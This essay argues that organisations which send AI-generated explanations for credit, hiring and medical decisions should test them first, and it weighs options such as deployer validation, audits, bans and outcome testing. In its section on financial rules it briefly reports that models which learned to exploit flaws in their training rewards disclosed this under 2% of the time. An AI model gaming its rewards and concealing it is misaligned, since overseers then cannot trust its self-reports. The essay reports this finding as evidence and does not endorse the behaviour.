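In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. She means being able to have a say in an institution's rules, plan ahead to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this after his arrest because nobody tells him the charge or the rules.

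A right limits what other people may do, so Vredenburgh sets conditions for recognising one. The right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, no alternative can protect that interest equally well, and the burden must be tolerable for everyone affected. She argues that self-advocacy is an important enough interest in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, either because the institutions use coercion, as courts do, or because they control things people need, such as credit.

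Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfair treatment. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known they had anything to complain about unless they were told why the employers thought the test was relevant.

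An explanation helps with any of this only if it is true. Vredenburgh calls false explanations "useless or harmful" because people who believe them fail to challenge a decision when they should, or change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals. The loan applicant, for example, stayed in her job for two years, but her score did not change.

A true account of the general rule is sometimes enough. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in half the year and claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The algorithm assigns her A$1,000 for each of those 13 fortnights without income, and she gets a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong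 without needing an explanation of their own case.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for an account of the rules, not of everything that went into each decision. She thinks a simple model can supply those rules if its outputs match the complicated model's. That standard is too weak, because outputs can match for the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's example of race and re-arrest. Vredenburgh does recognise the danger of a "misleading pseudo-explanation". She would rule out an opaque system that imposes serious harms or decides entitlements if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules.

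Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right. They agree that explanations must be reliable and independently checkable to help people advocate for themselves. But they argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. A theatre director might recognise the right actor without having known what she was looking for, and choose worse if she had to stick to reasons she could prove. Cordasco and Véliz think that decision-makers who do owe a full explanation owe it for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

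In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. Seth Lazar starts from political power instead. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them.

These doubts don't excuse the job letter. The lender had fixed its criteria before she applied, so its decision was not open-ended. If the lender had no duty to give a reason, it could have said nothing, but that didn't entitle it to give a false one.

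### Is a false explanation worse than none?

An applicant who is given a false reason for a decision can't plan any better than one who is given none, and she stops looking for the real reason because she thinks she has it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poor explanation could do more harm than a prediction with no explanation. One of its examples is a credit decision explained by "employment stability" when the model does not use that factor. The paper does not measure how often such harm happens and calls for research on it.

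People may also accept a reason just because someone has given one. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, describe a 1978 experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People were more likely to agree if the request included "because I have to make copies", although that is true of everyone in the queue.

Whether an unreliable explanation is better than none depends on what the recipient does with it. Suppose a tool finds the right reason with probability *p*. If the applicant acts on a true reason, she gets her loan a year sooner, which is worth £2,000 to her. If she acts on a false one, she gives up £10,000 in wages. On average, she gains by acting on the letter only if

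2,000 × *p* > 10,000 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 83%. If acting on a false reason would cost her only an afternoon's paperwork, a much less reliable tool would still be useful. But she can't make this comparison unless she knows roughly how reliable the tool is, and the letter gives her no idea.

Unlike silence, a false explanation gives people something to disprove. CK had a disclosed score to compare with her refusal, and a firm that had told her nothing would have been harder to catch. This only helps people who have something to compare the explanation with, and the loan applicant had nothing. For her, silence would have been better than the job letter and worse than the credit-use letter. Making up an explanation is much harder to justify than giving none, which Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*,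 argues may at times be justified.

### Giving a reason without grounds for it

Suppose a clerk at the lender draws a reason from a hat and gets "credit use", which happens to be correct. The letter is true and helps the applicant. She would still have a complaint if she found out, as a patient would if a pharmacist had filled her prescription from an unlabelled bottle that happened to contain the right tablets. By stating a reason, the lender invited her to rely on knowledge of the decision that it did not have. That was careless even though the reason was correct, because she could have based her plans on a wrong one.

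This is a smaller wrong than costing her £10,000, but it explains why it is wrong to send out untested reasons before anyone knows which are false.

The same expectation applies in ordinary conversation. Zerilli and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that people should say only what they believe. Grice also thought they should not say things without adequate evidence. A bank manager who passes on an untested tool's explanation breaks this second rule, even if the manager sincerely believes it.

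A deployer that passes on a tool's output may be lying, indifferent to the truth, or honestly mistaken. The deployer lies if it knowingly writes "income" when the tool gave the applicant's college as the main reason. Alice's lender did not strictly lie, because the extra income and experience would have got her the loan. If it left out gender to stop her complaining, it still meant to deceive her.

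An organisation can be indifferent to whether its explanations are true without having bad intentions or believing that they are false. A bank might buy a tool and connect it to its letter template because its staff need something to put in the space for reasons, and never ask whether those reasons are right. This can easily happen in a large organisation, where the analyst who knows that the tool fails on the new model may never read the letters, and the manager who signs them may never see the analyst's results.

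A false letter counts as an honest error only if the bank made some effort beforehand to prevent it, for example by comparing the tool's reasons with reruns of the model on a fair sample of cases and fixing the problems it found. If a false letter still gets through, the bank has made a mistake without being careless, and it should correct the letter once it finds out. If the bank keeps using the tool after learning that the tool regularly makes the same mistake, it can no longer call the error honest.

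Many deployers will fall in between, believing the tool works but having only the supplier's word for it. How far that excuses them depends on what they could have found out. Some commercial tools did badly in FinRegLab's tests, so a bank that can query its own model has little excuse for relying on the supplier's claims. A small clinic that can't run tests has a better excuse, especially if an independent body has tested the tool.

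These are all faults of the deployer, whether or not a language model can itself be honest or dishonest.

### When a simplification becomes misleading

Every explanation leaves something out, so a deployer might object that nobody can be expected to give a completely true one. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who explains that the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch. The explanation is good even though it leaves out nearly all of the physics, chemistry and mechanics. Engineers likewise use Newton's physics to explain why a bridge will collapse under a certain load, although later physicists have improved on it.

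On this view, missing details matter only if they affect "which point of intervention is selected", meaning what someone would change to get a different result. The driver can press the clutch next time, and the engine will keep running. But suppose the clutch cable had also snapped. It would still be true that the driver forgot the pedal, but pressing it would have made no difference. Anyone who relied on the explanation would press the pedal, stall again and not know why.

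By this test, the credit-use letter is a fair simplification. It leaves out income, but the applicant can follow its advice and get the loan. Both reasons in the notice from Shanklin and colleagues' example are true, but the notice fails the test because it could lead the applicant to look for an error in the wrong place.

A simplification is misleading if the recipient would act differently once she knew what it left out, whether to improve her position, correct an error or challenge the decision. The test includes challenges because people use explanations to contest decisions as well as to get a better result next time. Alice's letter gave her advice that worked, but the fact about gender that it left out would have changed what she did. She might have complained instead of waiting two years.

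A driver knows that the clutch matters from having stalled and restarted. Unless a lender has changed the inputs and seen what happens, it does not know that its simplified explanation is harmless. Cardiff University's post accepts that explanation methods sometimes leave out crucial details, and that it is reasonable to ask how anyone can tell when they do.

### Do people meet the same standard?

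A loan officer may also be wrong about her own reasons, and nobody reruns her decision to check them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than people can provide. They support some kind of right to explanation, but think it should offer the sort of reasons people give one another, because details of a system's inner workings are rarely useful to someone deciding what to do. The law firm Debevoise makes a similar argument in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), using the example of a loan officer who could not say exactly how her view of the economy had affected a refusal. Three experiments in Bonezzi et al. (2022) suggest that people do apply this double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

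People can be wrong about their own choices. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas and pick their favourite. The shoppers then sampled their choice again and explained why they had preferred it. In some trials, the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers, so the shoppers were sampling the one they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of these switches, and in the rest they accepted the jam or tea they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

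*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) questions the sceptical conclusions about introspection that researchers have drawn from an older experiment, in which people tended to choose the right-most of several identical pairs of stockings and never mentioned its position. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which people may still be able to observe in themselves. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who has been refused a loan. If her application failed because it was at the bottom of the pile, she would not learn that from an accurate description of how the officer assessed it.

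Human reasons are often unreliable, but a model's explanation can be tested by running the model again. This doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, and Zerilli and colleagues object mainly to demands for that access. One explanation they favour tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. The insurer can check this by changing her share of night driving to 10% and rerunning the model.

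Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision in this way, because the officer would remember the application. Researchers can test employers for bias by sending them matched CVs, but this reveals a pattern across many decisions, not the reason for one of them. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if machines could do much better than people. They did not think this applied to transparency, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than humans. But reruns do make algorithms more transparent than humans, at least for questions about what would have changed the result, so it is not a double standard to expect more of algorithms on those questions.

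Scale is another difference. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court also affects millions of people, and that standards should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides. That is a good principle, but it is a reason to check the explanations. If a lender refuses 100,000 people and its tool gives 8% of them a false reason, 8,000 people are misinformed, possibly all by the same mistake. The lender could prevent many of these errors by finding one fault. A hundred loan officers would make different mistakes, which are harder to correct but less likely to mislead everyone in the same way.

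Hill adds in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human thinking is opaque in fairly stable and uniform ways, while AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. An applicant who faces a human officer therefore knows which prejudices to suspect, but an AI system may discriminate in new ways, and its discrimination may be hidden in new ways.

A human decision-maker can also be held to what she says. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people tend to bring their later behaviour into line with the reasons they give. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then handed them the other picture. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and when they later saw the same pair again, they tended to choose the face they had defended. A loan officer who says she refused someone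 for being new in a job will face awkward questions if she approves the next applicant who is also new in a job. A separate explanation tool has no such effect on the model, so the same false reason can appear in many refusal letters.

This reply has limits. A loan officer who starts to follow her stated reason makes her future decisions more predictable, but that doesn't make the explanation true for the person she has already refused. Developers can also tie a model's decisions to its explanations, as Luo and colleagues did with language models. And a bank can itself take responsibility for the reasons by answering questions about them and correcting any that turn out to be false. If nobody at the bank does this, the applicant has no one who must defend the reason, as even a confused loan officer would have had to.

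### Would a warning be enough?

A bank could avoid misleading people by admitting that nobody has tested whether the stated reason affected its decision. This would be honest, unlike a general note about possible errors, because the bank would claim only what it knows.

Even with an honest warning not to trust the letter, the applicant would not know what to do instead. She could not decide whether to risk acting on the stated reason, because she would not know whether the tool is right 60% or 95% of the time. A warning that included a tested error rate would be much more useful, but a bank that had measured the error rate would already have done much of the checking.

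A warning that an explanation has not been checked is also a poor excuse for skipping an easy check. The warning is honest, but a lender that sends it instead of running a single query saves little effort and leaves the applicant with a risk she cannot reduce. Martens and colleagues point out that users now have to judge the quality of explanations for themselves, and support proposals to make the developers of explanation tools disclose the risks to regulators in advance.

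A clear warning is enough for some people, such as someone who asks a chatbot why it recommended a film and can simply watch something else. But a person applying for housing support can't go to a competing council. Borrowers are often somewhere in between. Vredenburgh thinks personalised explanations matter less where lenders use a variety of scoring models, since someone rejected under one model may pass under another. Borrowers lose that option if every lender buys its scores from the same bureau.

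People who have no real choice do not accept the risk of a false explanation just by reading a warning about it. The organisation owes them a reason that it has adequate grounds to believe. If it can't provide one, it should say so. Since that admission alone would not help them, it should also offer another way to challenge the decision, such as a fresh assessment by someone who does not rely on the tool.

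They may also need help to use a true explanation. Vredenburgh describes how, after Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had missed a signature or left out a document, but now they had nobody to call. She wants institutions to provide experts and advocates free of charge, who could also compare many people's cases and notice patterns that no individual would see. For less serious decisions, she suggests using an AI system as the expert, to generate explanations on request, but someone would then have to check those explanations as well.

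## Should checking be required?

The cases differ in who holds the model, who could test an explanation and how much harm a false one does.

| Case | Who holds the model | Who could check | What a check would establish | What a false explanation can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK's credit score | The credit bureau | The bureau, or a court or authority with comparison cases | Whether the stated formula produced the scores | A refused phone contract that she can't contest |
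| A US loan refusal | The lender | The lender | Whether the stated factor affected the score | Years spent fixing the wrong thing |
| Alice's loan refusal | The lender | An auditor with the model, code and seeds | Whether the lender followed its own rule for choosing explanations | Discrimination that she never challenges |
| A language model's self-explanation | The developer | Anyone who can rerun the model many times | Whether a stated fact affected the answer | Almost nothing for a film tip, a job for a rejected candidate |
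| A diagnostic tool | The developer | The developer, or a hospital that can rerun scans | Whether the model relied on the highlighted area | The wrong treatment |
| Hiring software | The developer | The developer, or an employer with access to the old version | Whether the displayed reason affected the score | A rejection that the applicant wrongly accepts |
| Houston's teacher scores | SAS | Only SAS | Whether SAS calculated the score correctly | A teaching job |
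| SCHUFA's new score | SCHUFA, which has published the points | Anyone who knows their own data | Whether the points add up to the score | Little, because the borrower can find the mistake |

In most of these cases, the organisation best able to check an explanation has little reason to do so. A lender that tests the explanations in its letters may discover that it has misled thousands of people. A doctor has good reason to want a true explanation but usually can't test one.

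### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A developer debugging its own model wants the truth, but a bank that has refused a loan would rather give reasons that the applicant can't use against it. It can do this without lying by choosing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, or by choosing among models that predict about equally well but produce different explanations.

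In their experiments on a standard dataset of German borrowers, with 20 facts about each, there were more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for every person. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. In a breast cancer dataset, the feature attributions for a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from those for a model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful.

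Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that post-hoc explanations are trivial or harmful when interests conflict. They recommend that an examiner who can query a model ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women.

This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it doesn't justify leaving the letters unchecked. Two letters can give different reasons and both be true, but the job letter is still false. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner who can query the model can test whether explanations are consistent with it. And the applicant bases her plans on the letter, not on the lender's approval rates.

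They treat medical diagnosis as partly cooperative. But some developers can avoid FDA regulation by showing doctors the basis for each recommendation, which gives them a commercial interest in explanations that look reviewable, whether or not those explanations are true.

### What official bodies ask for

In a 2021 NIST report, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are meant to explain themselves. One is "explanation accuracy", which means that an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced an output or how the system works. They give the example of an examiner who compares photographs of faces with help from an algorithm. If the algorithm gives her wrong information about which parts of the face are useful, she may reach the wrong conclusion. Phillips and colleagues set no minimum level of accuracy, partly because engineers and the public need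 different levels of detail and partly because researchers were still developing ways to measure accuracy.

Financial supervisors mostly approach the subject through rules on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty or misused model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed five countries' guidelines in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Many of the guidelines never mention explainability, but they require firms to document their models and have each model's soundness assessed by people who did not build it. The paper warns that explanation tools can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

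It also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which insurers might be allowed to deploy a complex model only with an explanation tool such as LIME or Shapley values. This condition would guarantee an explanation, but the explanation could be false. The association recognises that these tools have limits, and suggests that insurers consider simpler models when the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

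Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, came closer to requiring checks. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its draft guideline E-23 of November 2023 expected validators to ensure that a model is understandable to the people concerned with it. In July 2026, Friesen reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. An understandable account would not be enough, since the job letter was understandable but did not prove how the AI made its decision.

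*Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposes a stricter test and applies it to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The test breaks a model into parts and requires a claim about each, with evidence that the claim is true. One claim is that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, and the evidence is the number that multiplies age in the formula. The test also requires a claim about how the parts combine, because the separate effects of age and blood pressure do not show whether the model adds or multiplies them.

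PREDICT passed with 17 such claims, covering its 12 inputs, four groups of inputs and the model as a whole. Generative AI drafted the claims, and the researchers checked them by hand against the original publications. A neural network with only four inputs and two layers of 16 units is much harder to break down. It has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets to explain, and nothing in its structure suggests where to start. A model that simply adds up 10,000 inputs might also fail, because saying that it adds them up explains little. A model can also pass the test and still be wrong about hearts, because the evidence covers only what the model does.

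### Does mathematics rule out accurate explanations?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that no explanation much simpler than a model can match it everywhere. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the whole model. The complexity of a model *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all its outputs. For an explanation *g*, the theorem is

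if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is short. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, the short program for the explanation would also reproduce the model. The model's shortest program would then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that it was.

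Suppose a lender uses a model that refuses everyone with high credit use. It approves everyone with low credit use except people who have both an unsteady income and missed payments. The lender explains the model with a shorter rule, "we approve people with low credit use". The model and the rule both refuse everyone with high credit use. The table shows the applicants with low credit use.

| Applicants with low credit use | Model | Short rule |
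|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no missed payments | Approve | Approve |
| Steady income, missed payments | Approve | Approve |
| Unsteady income, no missed payments | Approve | Approve |
| Unsteady income, missed payments | Refuse | Approve |

The short rule is wrong about applicants with low credit use, an unsteady income and missed payments. Adding an exception for them would correct the rule but make it as long as the model. Without the exception, the rule's error rate equals these applicants' share of the total, so the error matters much more if they make up 30% of applicants than if they make up 1%.

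Rao concludes more broadly that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error together. But the proof measures worst-case error, so for a yes-or-no decision, an explanation that is wrong about one person in a million counts as just as bad as one that is wrong about half of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a requirement that limits how often explanations are wrong, such as one that allows errors for up to 1% of real applicants.

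Rao recommends rules of this kind, with a stated maximum error that is lower for riskier uses. Rao criticizes regulation that demands "full explainability" without specifying how much error is acceptable. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on the theorem, adds that all the disagreements might fall on inputs that never occur in practice. They may start to matter if the inputs change, for example when a hospital begins to treat a new group of patients. A deployer should therefore record which cases it tested and watch for changes in the inputs.

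A short explanation won't be able to meet a stated error rate for every model. If a model's decisions followed no pattern, a much shorter explanation would almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Models that learn from data normally do follow patterns, but someone has to measure how well a short explanation captures them.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a letter that makes a claim about one person. "We would have approved you at 60%" can be exactly true however complicated the model is, because it describes only one other output of the model.

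### The case that current methods fail financial rules

Guo and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that no current method can meet the requirements of six regulatory frameworks when a financial firm uses a language model. Their position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML examines frameworks covering the EU, the US, the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and the BIS.

Each kind of explanation fails differently. Computing exact Shapley values for a 300-token loan application would require 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) if each token counts as an input. LIME can rank the same factors differently when rerun on the same case. Models' explanations of their own behavior leave things out, and models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Guo and colleagues note that 72% of UK financial firms now use AI and that US lenders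 must explain adverse decisions across more than $5 trillion of consumer credit. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater".

The paper considers six counterarguments, including hybrid architectures and regulation based on outcomes. In a hybrid, a language model might extract an applicant's income and debts from bank statements and a points table then make the decision. The reasons for the decision would come from the table, but someone would still have to check that the language model had read the statements correctly.

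*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes financial firms experimenting with language models that explain the output of an existing model. It warns that the explanations may be plausible without being faithful. This is a serious problem if the existing model is a neural network, but if it is a points table, the firm can compare the explanation with the table.

The calculation about Shapley values is also a weaker objection than it looks. A lender could group the tokens into 12 facts, such as income and missed payments, which would leave only 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Testing each combination 30 times, to allow for random variation, would take about 123,000 runs per applicant. This would be expensive for every applicant but feasible for a sample. Guo and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that a language model can't yet supply reliable principal reasons on demand.

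### Validation by the deployer

Regulators could require anyone who sends an explanation to test it first and keep the evidence. Unlike a later audit or lawsuit, this test can catch a false reason before anyone acts on it. The CFPB's withdrawn endnote and the Earnest settlement both pointed toward such a requirement.

A lender could test a random sample of its letters. If it tested 299 and found no false ones, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its letters were false. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations of language models cost $1–2 each, and at that price testing 299 letters would cost about $300–600. Staff would cost more than computing, and the lender would need a new sample whenever it changed the model. It should also sample small groups separately, because a general sample could easily miss an error that affects a single postcode.

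Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a suitable record, called a Validity Case. An institution writes down the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence supports, and an independent reviewer examines this. The institution also specifies what it will do if the evidence fails, which may include reconsidering past decisions. They designed the Validity Case for claims about people, such as "this applicant is unsuitable", but it would work equally well for claims about models. It would also fill a gap in Earnest's settlement, which did not require the company to correct old notices.

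The obvious weakness of requiring checks is that companies would be testing themselves. Because there are competing measures of faithfulness, a lender could pass by choosing one that favors its explanations. A regulator would have to set the measure, or at least make the lender choose it before seeing the results.

This policy suits lenders that hold their own models, and employers whose contracts let them rerun old applications. A hospital or small business without that access can't do the testing, so the developer should have to do it and pass the results on to its customers.

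### Testing by a regulator or independent auditor

An outside tester has less reason to want a good result. One test can also protect many people, since a fault in hiring software affects applicants at every company that uses it. A thousand small employers could not each investigate the product, and even if they could, they would waste money repeating the same work.

The main difficulty in testing is getting access to the model. A regulator that has secured access to test for discrimination can also test a sample of explanation letters with relatively few extra queries. Bordt and colleagues object that explanations become redundant once the tester can query the model, but the two tests find different faults. A model that treats men and women equally may still come with letters that cite the wrong factor for a decision.

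The work and expertise that checking requires are a harder problem. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could fully review a system built by a large team, even with the source code and training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that financial regulators must invest in training staff to evaluate AI models. A regulator with limited staff will examine few companies, and the others may reasonably expect not to be examined.

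Outside testing is therefore best reserved for products that affect many people or can do serious harm, such as credit scores, hiring software and diagnostic tools. It is also the natural way to resolve disputes like CK's, where the authority may already hold the secret formula. Records kept by deployers would make these tests much cheaper, because the regulator could start with the deployer's own results and rerun some of the tests.

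### Checks that recipients can make

A borrower who can add up SCHUFA's points doesn't have to trust SCHUFA, an auditor or a regulator. She also knows things about herself that they don't, such as how long she has lived at her address. If millions of people can check their own scores, a widespread mistake is unlikely to stay hidden for long.

Most people won't check an explanation, and a company shouldn't be able to excuse a false one by saying that the customer could have caught it. The people who most need a correct explanation may have the least time or confidence to test it. Consumer organisations could test explanations for them if the company published its formula or let outsiders query the model.

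The main drawback for the company is lost secrecy. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together can expose a system's proprietary details even if one alone does not. Limiting queries helps only if customers don't share their results. Some companies might also have to accept less accurate predictions to make their model simple enough to publish.

This policy works best for scores based on a few facts that people know about themselves. PREDICT is a good candidate, because it has only 12 inputs and its equations are published. The policy also suits public bodies, which have a weaker claim to commercial secrecy and make decisions that people can't avoid. It does little for a patient with an X-ray, who couldn't check which pixels mattered even if she had the whole model.

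### Banning models whose explanations cannot be validated

Bordt and colleagues argue that neither explanations nor regulation can fully remove deployers' discretion, so a regulator that is unwilling to give them any has to forbid black boxes. A ban also puts the burden on the party that chose the complicated model. If the law entitles an applicant to accurate reasons and a lender picks a model that cannot supply them, it is fair to tell the lender to pick another.

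Requiring checkable explanations means losing the benefits of any better model that cannot provide them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may need to accept complex models with limited explainability if they perform better and have adequate safeguards. In a commentary on the BIS paper, CDBF notes that applying the existing rules strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. In the 2023 trial with hospital clinicians, the standard model's predictions made diagnoses more accurate even without an explanation. Banning that model because nobody could validate its highlighted images would harm patients, and the hospital could turn the images off instead.

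A ban also needs a definition of an explanation that "cannot be validated". The test that PREDICT passed does not provide one, because *Explanation Beyond Intuition* offers it only as a sufficient condition for explainability, and a model that fails may be explainable in some other way. According to the paper, producing and verifying the claims also takes a lot of time. A narrower definition would cover very few explanations, because someone can test at least one counterfactual on almost any model that they can rerun.

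A regulator can restrict a model without banning it. Banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a minimum amount of capital that applies whatever the AI calculates. The minimum limits the damage from a mistake that nobody understands. It has no obvious equivalent for someone refused a loan, who needs the decision or its reasons to be right.

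A full ban is easiest to justify when the law requires reasons, people can't go elsewhere and a readable model performs about as well. Decisions on welfare benefits will often meet these conditions, and many credit decisions based on ordinary financial records may too, but image-based diagnosis usually will not.

### Testing outcomes instead

Regulators could also examine models' effects on people instead of requiring individual explanations. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing models, advise companies to examine actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as those in different age bands or locations. They recommend treating explanations as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model is fair.

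This approach can expose faults that a convincing explanation would hide. For example, a hospital could compare a model's mistakes on X-rays from portable and fixed machines. If the model relied on the portable machine's label, it would diagnose pneumonia in far too many of the patients scanned with that machine. The hospital would find the fault without having to interpret any highlighted images.

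But good overall results do little to help someone whose own case went wrong. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in every age group, and nearly all the borrowers repay. If it refuses one applicant because her credit limit was recorded wrongly, those figures barely change, and unless the lender gives her a reason, she won't know which record to check.

Mukundan and colleagues object more fundamentally that accurate predictions do not by themselves justify a decision. In their example, a model correctly predicts how long employees will stay in a job, and an employer rejects an applicant because it takes a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so the prediction does not measure diligence. The employer also learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so its records may contain little information about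 the applicants it wrongly turned away.

Outcome testing needs reliable results to compare with the predictions, and often sensitive data about the groups people belong to. It is a sensible replacement for explanations in diagnostic tools, whose predictions hospitals can compare with later diagnoses, and in low-stakes recommendations. In credit and employment it can only supplement explanations, because people need reasons in order to correct mistakes and challenge decisions, and the law often entitles them to some.

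### How much error to allow

A rule that requires checking has to specify how many false explanations are too many. CDBF reports that the BIS paper proposes tying the required explainability to how critical the use is, with lower demands on an internal chatbot than on a system that affects customers. The recipient's break-even point suggests an upper limit. The loan applicant, who could gain £2,000 or lose £10,000 by acting on a letter, benefits on average only if fewer than about 17% of such letters are false. That limit is far too high for a legal standard, because the people who receive false reasons bear all the losses and share none of the gains. But if the share of false letters exceeds it, even the average recipient would do better to ignore the explanation, and the organisation has no good reason to send it.

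Regulators should therefore require explanations to have a tested error rate well below this limit whenever people are likely to base important plans or medical decisions on them. Whoever can rerun the model should bear this duty. An organisation that can't meet the standard should send no explanation unless the law entitles the recipient to one. In that case, it should use a model whose reasons it can verify.
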